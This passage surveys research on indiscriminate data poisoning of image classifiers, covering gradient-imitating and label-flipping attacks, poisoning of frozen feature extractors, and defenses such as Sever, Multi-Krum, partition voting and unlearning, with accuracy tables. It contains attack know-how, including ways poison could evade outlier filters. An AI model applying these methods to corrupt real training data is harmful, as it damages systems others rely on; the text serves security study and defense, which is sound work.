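Bouaziz and colleagues tried three harmful gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the batch's average gradient so that training raises the loss. When the poisoned share of the batch, α, is 1%, the poison gradient must be more than 99 times as large as the clean one to do this. The orthogonal attack is meant only to make the average gradient perpendicular to the clean one, which should stall training.

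The third, Little is Enough, was originally a way to hide from servers that discard unusual gradients. For each weight, it takes the average clean gradient $g$ and shifts it by a multiple $z$ of the standard deviation σ across individual examples, which gives the poison's gradient:

$$g_p = g - z\sigma$$

The attacker picks the $z$ that moves the server's result furthest. A server that filters gradients will reject a very large shift, which keeps $z$ moderate. Under plain averaging, however, the result moves by $\alpha z \sigma$, which grows in proportion to $z$, so only the attacker's search range limits $z$. The attack then favors images with very large gradients, despite its name.

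### What the attacker sees, and when

The attacker knows the optimizer, the rule for combining gradients, and the victim's weights at every step. The attacker does not see the clean batch or the training set, but has other images from the same distribution. By contrast, the attackers in TGDA and gradient canceling know the clean training data but not the victim's weights during training.

The timing matters even more, because the attacker replaces each poisoned image at the next step, so the image only has to do harm at the network's current weights. Someone who publishes a fixed data set needs images that keep doing harm as the weights change during a later training run. Geiping's gradient matching also imitates a harmful gradient, but it prepares the poison before training.

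The budget also has a different meaning here, because α is the poisoned share of each batch, the same kind of fraction as λ, and every batch gets new poison. Over the 50 epochs of these experiments, a 1% share requires about half as many distinct poisoned images as there are clean ones. The attacker needs fewer if training collapses early, but must be ready to keep supplying them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

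The main victim was the small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the size of recent gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues ran each setting four times, with different initial weights and data splits, and varied α from 1% to 48%.

When the attacker could send gradients directly, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, at α = 1% with either optimizer. Poisoned images were less effective. With SGD and 1% poison, images made for gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack at most slowed training slightly. Images made for Little is Enough caused three of the four runs to diverge, even though every pixel was in the normal range, and the headline result comes from these runs. Little is Enough probably worked better partly because it requires a large gradient,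 while the other two attacks require only a change of direction.

With Adam, the same procedure never reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to chance. The table gives the best validation accuracy and, in brackets, the epoch in which the network reached it.

| Poisoned share of batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) |
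| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

The attack mainly slows training. At a 20% poison share, gradient ascent delays the best epoch from the 4th to the 34th, which would be expensive for a large model. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the weaker damage to Adam's rescaling, which prevents abrupt divergence. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradients sent directly also ruined the network under Adam. The poisoned images evidently didn't reproduce those gradients closely enough.

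*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* found a similar limit for data forging, which disguises what a model trained on by replacing training batches with other examples that have nearly the same gradients. Current methods cannot match the gradients closely enough to fool a careful verifier. A poisoner can accept a much rougher match, since the gradient only has to harm the model.

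Bouaziz and colleagues also tested a defense, Multi-Krum, which discards gradients that lie far from their neighbours and averages the rest. They set it to tolerate 10% malicious gradients. At a 5% share, it discarded practically all the images made for gradient ascent but kept 91% of those made for Little is Enough, and accuracy fell drastically. Poisoned images that passed the filter did not always do harm, however. Overall, Multi-Krum made training more robust but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

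They repeated the attack on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained with Adam. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack could destroy its accuracy, but only when a high share of the data was poisoned, while Little is Enough only slowed training. On the convolutional network, requiring the poison to stay close to real images also weakened the attack.

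### Does this contradict the fixed-data results?

Access to a network's weights does not guarantee that an attacker can do more damage than a fixed poisoned data set. At a 3% budget, TGDA's fixed poison lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by 4.29 points. An attacker who could respond to every update drove accuracy down to 10% when training used SGD with plain averaging. Under Adam, the same kind of attacker lowered accuracy by less than two points at a 5% share. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the Adam figures come from each run's best epoch, which hides any later decline.

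Gradient canceling is meant to make training settle at a bad model, whereas poison that imitates malicious updates makes training diverge, so the threshold τ that Lu, Kamath and Yu derived doesn't rule it out. But a victim can see training diverge. Keeping the weights from the best epoch limited the damage, and a victim could also restart with a different optimizer or cap the size of each example's gradient. Hong and colleagues found that capping gradients and adding noise halved the damage from random label flips but did little against a stronger indiscriminate attack.

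The result shows that ordinary-looking pixel values can wreck a deep network, at least in a single training step when the attacker knows the network's weights. A revealing next experiment would be to save all the poison from a successful run and train a new network on it from different initial weights, which is the kind of test Lu and colleagues applied to TGDA. Bouaziz and colleagues leave attacks with fewer interventions to future work. In the version published in December 2025, they call the 1% result a worst-case attack and describe the threat model as impractical for now.

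They argue that poisoned shares of 1% or more are realistic, citing estimates that bots make up 5% to 15% of Twitter users. These estimates support the assumed quantity of poison but not the assumed access to the model's weights during training, because a bot operator can post a great deal without ever seeing them.

### Flipping labels only

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a far more restricted attacker, who cannot add images or change pixels and can only relabel some of the examples already in the batch. As in the gradient-inversion attack, which El-Mhamdi also worked on, the attacker makes new choices in every round.

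The attacker controls a fraction $k$ of the batch and may change the labels of a fraction $b$ of those examples, so at most a fraction $kb$ of the batch is mislabeled. In a batch of 64 with $k$ = 50% and $b$ = 10%, the attacker controls 32 examples and can relabel up to 3 of them.

For logistic regression with several classes, the best choice has a simple formula. Let $G_c$ be the part of the clean gradient that belongs to the weights for class $c$. Relabelling an input $x$ from class $y$ to class $c$ reduces the agreement between the poisoned and the clean gradient in proportion to

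$$(G_c - G_y) \cdot x$$

The attacker finds the most harmful wrong label for each example they control, ranks the examples by how much harm that label would do, and relabels those at the top. Each flip contributes separately to the average gradient, so this greedy choice is optimal for the current step. It may not be optimal over all of training, since a flip that does less harm now might lead to worse weights later.

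On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen label flips generally did more damage than the same number of random flips, both to logistic regression and to a two-layer network, which the proof does not cover. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that changing 5% of the labels can lower accuracy or make training unstable. For the same total number of flips, controlling many examples and relabeling a few often worked better than controlling a few and relabeling most of them, because the attacker had more examples to choose from.

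Capping gradient length would not help much here, because the attacker's average gradient was only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than that of honest participants. The difference is small because the images are genuine and only the labels are wrong.

The claim that label flips approach the harm of gradient attacks is based on tests with two more robust ways of combining gradients. One takes the median for each weight, and the other drops the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. On the two-layer network, label flips came close to the damage done by Little is Enough. The comparison somewhat favors the flips because it fixed the shift in Little is Enough at three standard deviations instead of tuning it. It also matched the share of changed labels to the share of malicious participants, although the label flipper may have access to many more examples than it changes.

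El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also let the attacker see the model's weights and gradients in every round, which is more than the gradient-inversion attacker sees. They suggest that an attacker without this access could train a surrogate model on the examples it controls, probably with weaker results. The realistic attackers they mention are crowd workers, insiders at a data provider and anyone who compromises a labelling tool. But an annotator who labels each image once, before training, could not carry out this attack, because it starts each round from the correct labels and picks new ones to change, so the same image can be labelled correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next.

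## Poisoning a classifier built on a frozen feature extractor

People often download a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, keep its weights fixed, and train a single new layer on their own labelled data. The fixed network, called a feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The new layer, called the linear head, gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the features.

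When the feature extractor is frozen, poisoned labelled data can change only the head, which is trained by multiclass logistic regression, a convex problem. But the attacker still has to supply images, which pass through a deep network before they affect the head. This setting can therefore help explain whether deep networks are hard to poison because their training is non-convex, or whether the reason might be the limits on what counts as a valid input.

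The main study is *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, by Lu, Kamath, Yu and Matthew Yang (2024). They assume that the extractor is trustworthy and that the attacker knows its exact weights, the clean training data and the training procedure, but can only add images.

The attacks were tested on two main tasks. In the first, a ResNet-18 learned features from the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and the head then trained on the same images with labels, reaching a clean accuracy of 89.71%. In the second, called transfer learning, a ResNet-50 learned features from ImageNet and the head trained on CIFAR-10, reaching a clean accuracy of 93.03%. Both extractors were trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one picture and different features to different pictures. Both tasks use all 50,000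 CIFAR-10 training images, so a 3% budget is 1,500 poisoned images.

*SaTML Rebuttal*, a set of replies to the paper's reviewers, uses a surveillance system to illustrate why an attacker might poison only the labelled stage when both stages use the same data. The system's owner trains the extractor on existing footage and later collects more labelled clips to train the head. The attacker contaminates those later clips.

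### Optimizing the images directly

Write $z = f(x)$ for the features of image $x$, and $p_k$ for the probability that the head gives to class $k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights for that class is

$$(p_k - y_k)\, z$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The image affects training only through $z$. Since $p_k - y_k$ always lies between −1 and 1, an example can have a very large gradient only if its features are very large. At a 3% budget, where the poison's gradient has to be about 33 times as long as the clean one, the attacker therefore has a strong reason to use extreme features.

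GC and TGDA need little adjustment. In GC, the attacker uses GradPC to change only the head's weights and has to cancel only the head's gradient. In TGDA, the total gradient accounts only for the head's response. With 512 features and ten classes, the head has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole ResNet-18.

On the first task, editing the head directly lowered accuracy by 36.56 points, and GC with 3% poison lowered it by 29.54. However, the poisoned images were noise, with values about 100 times as large as those of clean images. Lu, Yang and colleagues then clipped the values to the clean range and added a penalty on the squared distance between each poisoned image and the clean image it started from. Under these limits, GC lowered accuracy by only 2.50 points.

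### Choosing the features first

To make the constrained problem easier, Lu, Yang and colleagues split it into three steps, which they call a feature-targeted attack:

1. Edit the head with GradPC to obtain the target parameters.
2. Treat the clean images' features as the data set, and use GC to find poisoned feature vectors that cancel the clean gradient at the target.
3. Find images that look normal and have those features.

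Almost all the loss of strength happens in the third step. Adding the poisoned feature vectors directly to the head's training data, with a 3% budget, lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, practically the same as editing the head. The vectors were only about four times as large as normal ones. An attacker who can submit only images cannot inject features this way, so this result is an upper bound on what the third step can achieve.

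A feature vector can be unreachable because no input produces it, or because the only inputs that do are outside the valid range. Suppose an extractor turns a single pixel $x$, between 0 and 1, into the two features $(x, x^2)$. No value of $x$ produces the features (1, 0), and the closest match is (0.59, 0.35), at $x \approx 0.59$. The features (3, 9) come only from $x = 3$, which is outside the pixel range. Real extractors also have unreachable feature vectors. In a ResNet, each feature is an average of non-negative values, so no image produces a negative feature, but the second step does not exclude negative features.

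### Turning features back into images

One method, decoder inversion, trains a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct images from their features. A plain decoder produced poor copies because the extractor discards detail unnecessary for contrastive learning. Lu, Yang and colleagues added skip connections, which pass the decoder intermediate results from inside the extractor. Reconstructions of clean images became excellent, but the poison became weak because the intermediate results come from the clean image and largely determine the output. Changing the final features therefore has little effect on the picture.

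The other method, feature matching, optimizes each image separately. For every poisoned feature vector $\zeta$, it picks the training image $x_0$ whose features are closest, and then looks for the image $x$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x) - \zeta\|^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

The first term rewards matching the features, and the second keeps the image close to the original. Each of the 2,000 rounds takes a gradient step on the first term and then moves the image back toward $x_0$. With β = 0.25 and the initial learning rate of 0.1, the image moves back about 2.4% of the distance.

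The search for a starting image may weaken the attack. Each poisoned image takes the label of $x_0$, which may differ from the label GC used to compute $\zeta$. Because the gradient depends on the label, the poisoned images might then fail to cancel the clean gradient even if their features match perfectly. The experiments do not measure how much this reduces the damage.

Feature matching comes from a 2018 targeted attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which gives a poisoned image the features of one chosen test image. *SaTML Rebuttal* notes that this attack works better against a frozen extractor than against a network whose layers are all trained. One probable reason is that the target features come from a real image, so at least one valid image produces them, whereas gradient canceling may aim for features that no valid image produces.

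The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points for the first task. "With limits" means both clipping and the distance penalty.

| Attack | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 50% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA, no limits | 4.28 | 5.45 | 13.16 | 19.33 |
| TGDA, with limits | 2.19 | 2.26 | 6.04 | 11.05 |
| GC, no limits | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 36.56 |
| GC, with limits | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |
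| Poisoned features, no images | 36.61 | 36.68 | 35.62 | 37.56 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.10 | 11.06 | 17.46 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 7.38 | 13.56 | 20.54 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | 15.42 | 17.72 | 26.52 |

Feature matching with β = 0.25 keeps pixels in the normal range and does more damage than the constrained version of GC at every budget. Some of that advantage could come from changing the images more, since *SaTML Rebuttal* concedes that the two attacks' changes are hard to compare directly. Lowering β to 0.05 more than doubles the damage at a 3% budget, but it makes the noise easy to see and pushes pixel values to 5.5 times the normal range.

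The 50% column shows that extreme feature values are not the only obstacle. At budgets of 20% or more, the poisoned features are no larger than normal ones, and adding them directly lowers accuracy by more than 35 points. But the best images within the pixel range lower it by only 13.56 points. The attack cannot find ordinary images that produce the required combinations of feature values.

Lu, Yang and colleagues find this surprising, because tiny changes to an image can greatly change a network's features. But an attacker who wants to fool a classifier can push the features in any direction that changes the answer, whereas here the attacker has to match all 512 features.

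### Transfer to new data

Most of feature matching's apparent strength in transfer learning came from a minority of poisoned images with abnormally large values. With β = 0.25 and a 3% budget, the attack lowered accuracy by 21.53 points, but removing 181 such images from the 1,500 poisoned ones cut the drop to 7.21 points. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), removing 274 such images cut the drop from 33.45 points to 6.65, so weakening the penalty had strengthened the attack only by allowing more images with extreme values.

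The next table compares the main tasks with four others at a 3% budget. Every extractor except the first was trained on other data. CLIP is OpenAI's model for matching pictures with their captions, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and PatchCamelyon contains tissue scans, some of which show cancer. The last column excludes images with abnormal values.

| Extractor and labelled data | Clean accuracy | Drop, edited head | Drop, GC, no limits | Drop, GC, with limits | Drop, feature matching |
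|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (same data) | 89.71% | 36.56 | 29.54 | 2.50 | 6.30 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 43.64 | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 46.53 | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 44.55 | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 38.51 | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 50.13 | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

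In every row, GC without limits does at least 80% as much damage as editing the head, while GC with limits does less than a quarter as much.

Lu, Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is more vulnerable, especially when the new data differ greatly from the old. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of that difference, because the two main tasks also differ in architecture, number of features and image size. PatchCamelyon has only two classes, and the experiments used just 5,000 of its training images, so the attack needed 150 poisoned ones. Smaller training sets were easier to poison in earlier work too.

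### Noise on every image

Pretraining also weakens unlearnable examples. When Lu, Yang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, accuracy fell by 26.43 points for a network that started from pretrained weights and by 7.55 points when the extractor stayed frozen. For a network trained from random weights, they quote a 74.84-point drop from a 2021 paper by Huang and colleagues.

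Later work suggests that the early layers provide most of the protection. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of noise. With one kind, accuracy was 12.41% when they froze the last two of the network's four blocks, but 79.27% when they froze the first two. They argue that pretrained early layers respond to natural image structure and filter out noise that lacks it. Noise designed for the exact pretrained weights was a more effective attack, but it transferred poorly to other weights.

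This protection can fail. *When Priors Backfire* proposes BAIT, which learns one noise pattern per class. It adds the pattern for one class to pictures of another and adjusts it until a pretrained model predicts the pattern's class instead of the picture's. A pretrained ResNet-18 with all layers trainable reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise but only 14.40% with BAIT. Designing the error-minimizing noise on a pretrained model lowered accuracy only to 59.84%, so the change of objective mattered more than access to pretrained weights. However, BAIT modified every training image in these experiments.

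### Non-convex training or limits on inputs?

Attacks on a linear head mostly fail when restricted to ordinary images, which suggests that non-convex training is not the main obstacle. On CIFAR-10, the best attack within the pixel range lowers accuracy by 6 or 7 points at a 3% budget, not much more than the 5.54 points that TGDA achieved against a fully trained ResNet-18. Limits on inputs are therefore enough to make even a convex training problem fairly resistant. Even without input limits, TGDA lowered accuracy by only 4.28 points against the frozen ResNet-18, so it did not benefit from convexity.

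Convexity may still help GC. With 3% unrestricted poison, GC did 81% of its target's damage to the linear head, compared with 63% when all of ResNet-18's layers were trained. But the linear head's target was also easier to reach. Poisoning the features with a 3% budget brought the head to almost exactly its target's accuracy, while the full network's target had a proven threshold of 33%.

The effect of poison is easier to measure when the training problem is convex, because the single minimum rules out random differences between training runs. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained logistic regression on ResNet-18 features of CIFAR-10. Retraining without the poisoned examples changed the weights much more than retraining without random clean examples did.

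Lu, Yang and colleagues also suggest that valid poison is harder to make for a frozen extractor than for a network trained in full. Their evidence is that GC lost 27 points here, compared with about 10 in earlier work. The comparison is weak because the earlier test used MNIST and only clipped the pixels, while this one used CIFAR-10 and also penalized changes to the image.

A good feature extractor can also limit the damage from poisoning, even when the attacker does not have to produce images. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from LeNet and from ResNet-18 at different stages of training. The attacker could inject features directly but had to keep each one within the range found in clean data. Better extractors separated the classes more widely, and the damage fell.

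The attacker's problem is still non-convex, because the search for images runs through a deep network. Suitable images might exist that neither GC nor feature matching can find. *SaTML Rebuttal* suggests better optimization of the images as future work. Until someone tries it, the 6 or 7 points on CIFAR-10 measure what current attacks achieve, not a limit on all attacks.

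## How the attacks fare against filtering, unlearning and limited attacker knowledge

Most of the accuracy drops so far occurred when the victim trained on everything it received and the attacker knew almost everything about the victim. A victim could instead remove suspicious images before training, train more robustly, or try to undo the damage after discovering the poison. An attacker who knows less has to guess the victim's architecture, initial weights and data.

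### Filters and augmentation

Lu and colleagues tested four defenses against TGDA. A loss filter removes the training images that the model fits worst. An influence filter removes the images that most affect the trained model, as estimated by influence functions. Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes images whose gradients are outliers along one shared direction. MaxUp makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

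*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* reports results for GC against all of these except the loss filter. The table shows the drop in MNIST accuracy, in percentage points, at a 3% budget. A dash means there is no published result.

| Attack and victim | No defense | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pGAN, logistic regression | 2.52 | 2.49 | – | – | – |
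| pGAN, fully connected network | 1.09 | 1.07 | – | – | – |
| pGAN, convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| TGDA, logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| TGDA, fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| TGDA, convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| GC, logistic regression | 22.79 | – | 21.99 | 12.81 | 22.59 |
| GC, fully connected network | 6.10 | – | 5.59 | 3.22 | 6.08 |
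| GC, convolutional network | 9.55 | – | 8.57 | 5.55 | 9.39 |

The loss filter restores at most 0.02 points on the two networks. This is unsurprising for pGAN, whose discriminator steers the poison towards typical images. TGDA has no discriminator, but its poison keeps the original labels and, when made to attack the networks, looks much like ordinary digits. A network can fit such images well, so the loss filter has little to detect.

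The influence filter does only slightly better. It also fails on logistic regression, where influence estimates should be good, so inaccurate estimates in deep networks can't be the whole explanation. The filter scores images one at a time, and removing one of 1,260 poisoned images may change little while the other 1,259 remain.

MaxUp has almost no effect on TGDA. Lu and colleagues think this is partly because the attacker anticipates the victim's retraining. But the attacker in TGDA anticipates ordinary training, not training with MaxUp, so another possibility is that the poison doesn't depend on fine details that small random changes would destroy.

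Sever is the only one of the four defenses that makes much difference, and mainly against GC. On the two networks, it removes 42% to 47% of GC's damage but only 12% of TGDA's. On the convolutional network, it prevents 400 of the 955 extra test-set mistakes that GC causes and 13 of the 111 that TGDA causes. Lu and colleagues say Sever significantly reduces TGDA's effectiveness, but 13 fewer mistakes is a small reduction.

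The filters also removed as many points as the attacker's budget allowed, but a real victim would not know that budget and would have to choose between leaving poison in and throwing clean data away. The tests used only MNIST, so they don't show how well Sever would protect a ResNet-18 trained on photographs.

### Why Sever suits gradient canceling

Sever starts from a trained model and calculates the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each training example. It subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix of centered gradients. Each example then gets an outlier score:

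$$s_i = \big((g_i - \bar g) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The victim removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

Poisoned data can hold training at a bad model only if its gradient cancels the gradient of the clean data. With a 3% poisoning budget, the average poison gradient must therefore be about 33 times as large as the average clean gradient, however cleverly the attacker designs the images.

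In the earlier one-weight model with the target $w = 1$, the clean gradient is 1 and the poison's is −33.3 at a 3% budget, which gives scores of 1 and about 1,100. With a 100% budget, the poison's gradient is −1, so clean and poisoned data have the same score and Sever can't use it to determine which half to remove.

Sever also removes less of GC's damage as the poisoning budget grows. On the convolutional network, it removes 42% of the damage at a 3% budget, 18% at 10% and 12% at 100%. On logistic regression, the share falls faster, from 44% to 6% and then 3%.

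The same balance applies to TGDA, but TGDA leaves the victim close to its clean accuracy. The average clean gradient is probably small at such a model, so a gradient 33 times as large may still fall within the normal variation between images. If so, more harmful poison is easier for Sever to find, at least for a fixed budget.

Clipping GC's pixels to the normal range makes the poison weaker but also less conspicuous. On the convolutional network, Sever reduces the damage done by clipped poison from 5.87 to 4.36 points (26%). Unclipped poison still does more damage after filtering (5.55 points), so an attacker facing only Sever has no reason to clip.

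Even after clipping and defenses, GC still largely outperforms TGDA, as Lu, Kamath and Yu say. They say the same of gradient matching, but on the fully connected network, clipped GC lowers accuracy by 2.26 points after Sever, less than the 2.82 points for gradient matching with no defense.

None of these attacks was designed to evade Sever. Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add an explicit limit on the top singular value. This might work for TGDA, but it would restrict GC more, because limiting the poison's gradients also limits how bad a model the poison can hold in place. The attacker could then choose a milder target or shrink the target's weights to reduce the gradient that the poison must cancel.

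### Voting among thousands of small models

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, limits the influence of each poisoned image. The victim splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each image belongs to only one part, so one poisoned image can change at most one vote.

This gives a guarantee for individual predictions. Suppose 1,700 of 3,000 models classify a digit as a 3, 700 classify it as a 5, and the rest are split among other digits. Changing a vote from 3 to 5 narrows the gap by two, so 480 poisoned images could at most make the count 1,220 to 1,180, and the prediction would still be 3 whatever those images look like.

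Lu, Kamath and Yu tested DPA against GC on MNIST with a budget of 0.8%, which is at most 480 images. With 3,000 parts, DPA reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from GC from 2.77 to 1.52 points, and about half of the test images had certified predictions. But splitting the data leaves each model with at most about 20 training images and lowers clean accuracy from 99.13% to 93.15%, a much larger loss than the 1.25 points DPA recovers.

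The next table gives the resulting accuracies, calculated from the published drops. The calculation assumes that the drops under DPA are relative to DPA's own clean accuracy, because otherwise the poisoned vote would be more accurate than the clean one.

| Victim | One model, clean | One model, poisoned | 1,200 parts, clean | 1,200 parts, poisoned | 3,000 parts, clean | 3,000 parts, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
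| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% | 89.97% | 85.76% |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% | 92.37% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% | 93.15% | 91.63% |

Against GC at 0.8%, both networks are more accurate without DPA than with it. DPA helps only logistic regression, which loses little accuracy from the split and a lot from GC. A victim might still want DPA's guarantee, because it covers every attack within the budget, including ones not yet invented.

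### Newer filters

Recent work on filtering has focused on targeted and backdoor attacks. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that experts have inspected a small number of the victim's training images and confirmed some as clean and others as poisoned. They train a feature extractor on separate data to give similar images similar features, then use it to compare each remaining image with the verified ones. Their method treats an image as suspicious if it is closer to the verified poison than to the verified clean images.

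On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of triggerless targeted attacks, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues did not test it on TGDA, GC or pGAN. TGDA and pGAN each make all their poison with one generator, so a few confirmed examples might well be enough to find the rest. That would depend on the generator leaving a common trace in the features, which these experiments do not establish.

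Finding the first poisoned examples may be the hard part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons that changed an image's features but not its label. Missed poisons can also undermine filters that rely on a supposedly clean reference set. One such filter did worse than random selection when one of its 100 reference images was poisoned.

The drop in accuracy can itself alert the victim. A victim with trusted test data would almost certainly notice a 10-point drop on MNIST, but could more easily overlook a 1-point drop, especially without a clean model for comparison.

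### Removing the poison after training

A victim who discovers the poison after training can delete it and retrain from scratch. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximate "unlearning" methods, which adjust the existing model to remove the influence of chosen examples.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether such methods can undo a GC attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They made 750, 1,000 or 1,250 poisoned images, equal to 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% of the training set, with no limit on the pixel changes. GradPC generated the target weights, which were kept within a distance of 1 from the clean ones. The researchers acknowledge that such poison may be unrealistic, but chose it to give the unlearning methods a hard test. They gave these methods a complete list of the poisoned images and up to a tenth of the original training time, or 10 epochs.

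The simplest method continues ordinary training on the remaining clean data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the poisoned model's outputs on clean images and differ from them on the poison. CFk continues training only the last few layers (three in these tests), while EUk resets those layers and trains them from scratch. The table shows test accuracy after 10 epochs, averaged over eight runs. Retraining without the poison gave 89.24%.

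| Poisoned images | Before unlearning | Continued training | SCRUB | CFk | EUk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% | 85.48% | 71.20% | 49.90% |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% | 85.45% | 72.69% | 50.65% |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% | 84.15% | 63.80% | 43.26% |

Continued training recovers 80% to 87% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison, so the title *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* fits this kind of poison less well than the targeted and other kinds the paper covers. Pawelczyk and colleagues also say that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poison, but their table shows it recovering between half and three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

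Still, no method matched retraining. The retraining figure in the same table rises from 87.04% to 89.24% as the number of epochs increases from 2 to 10, so the retraining runs seem to have been as short as the unlearning runs. If so, retraining worked better than every unlearning method with the same amount of compute.

CFk and EUk made the model worse than before unlearning. Both leave the poisoned model's earlier layers unchanged, which would explain why accuracy didn't recover, but not why further training on clean data lowered it by up to 10 points under CFk. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisoned images, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the poison with ordinary training on the rest of the data, had the same result. One likely reason is that GC's poison has very large gradients, so even a few ascent steps on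 it can ruin the weights.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the limits of unlearning. One is that poison moves the weights further than ordinary images do, so undoing the change takes more steps. The other is that the poison moves the weights in directions that training on clean data cannot reverse. To test the second explanation, they generated 10,000 examples for a linear regression with 1,000 input variables, of which only 50 varied much, and added 1,000 points of GC poison. The step needed to undo the poison was nearly perpendicular to the gradients of the clean data.

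This matches the earlier observation that a poisoned point can shift the parameters most in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains. But these directions also tend to have little effect on clean predictions, so continued training may restore most of the accuracy while leaving much of the change in the weights. The remaining change matters more for privacy than for an availability attack.

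Unlearning also gives mixed results against cruder poison. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 after flipping the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A method that pushes many weights towards zero best balanced removing the poison with keeping accuracy. Another method, PGU, kept the model accurate with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

All these experiments assume that the victim has found every poisoned image. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that victims often find only some of them. Even full retraining then fails, because the remaining poison restores the attack. They studied hidden triggers, which a few leftover images can keep working. Leftover availability poison should do less damage as its share shrinks, but the damage may not be negligible. GC poison made for a 0.8% budget still lowered the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional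 network by 2.77 points.

### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

TGDA and GC assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data, model and training procedure. Lu and colleagues point out that attacks using only the training data, such as label flipping, are weak and often fail against deep networks.

To test an attacker with limited knowledge of the target model, TGDA poison was generated with one kind of model and used against the others. The table shows the accuracy drops on MNIST with a 3% poisoning budget.

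| Surrogate used by the attacker | Drop, logistic regression | Drop, fully connected network | Drop, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made with logistic regression does almost nothing to the fully connected or convolutional network. Poison made with the fully connected network hardly affects logistic regression, even though randomly chosen images with flipped labels lower its accuracy by 1.52 points. But poison made with the convolutional network works on all three models. It harms the fully connected network nearly as much as poison made for that network, and it harms logistic regression more than poison made for logistic regression.

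An attacker who doesn't know the victim should therefore use the convolutional surrogate, although TGDA then takes 75 hours instead of about one hour. The 3.22-point drop also shows that TGDA had not found the best poison for logistic regression when it attacked that model directly. It is unclear why the convolutional surrogate works so well, and results from three small models on one data set can't show whether the same would hold for a ResNet or a vision transformer.

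Results for other kinds of poisoning are mixed. DeepConfuse's noise worked on many architectures, but only because it covered every training image. Xu and colleagues note that targeted attacks perform far worse when they rely on surrogate models, and therefore assume a fully informed attacker.

### Weights, training procedure and data

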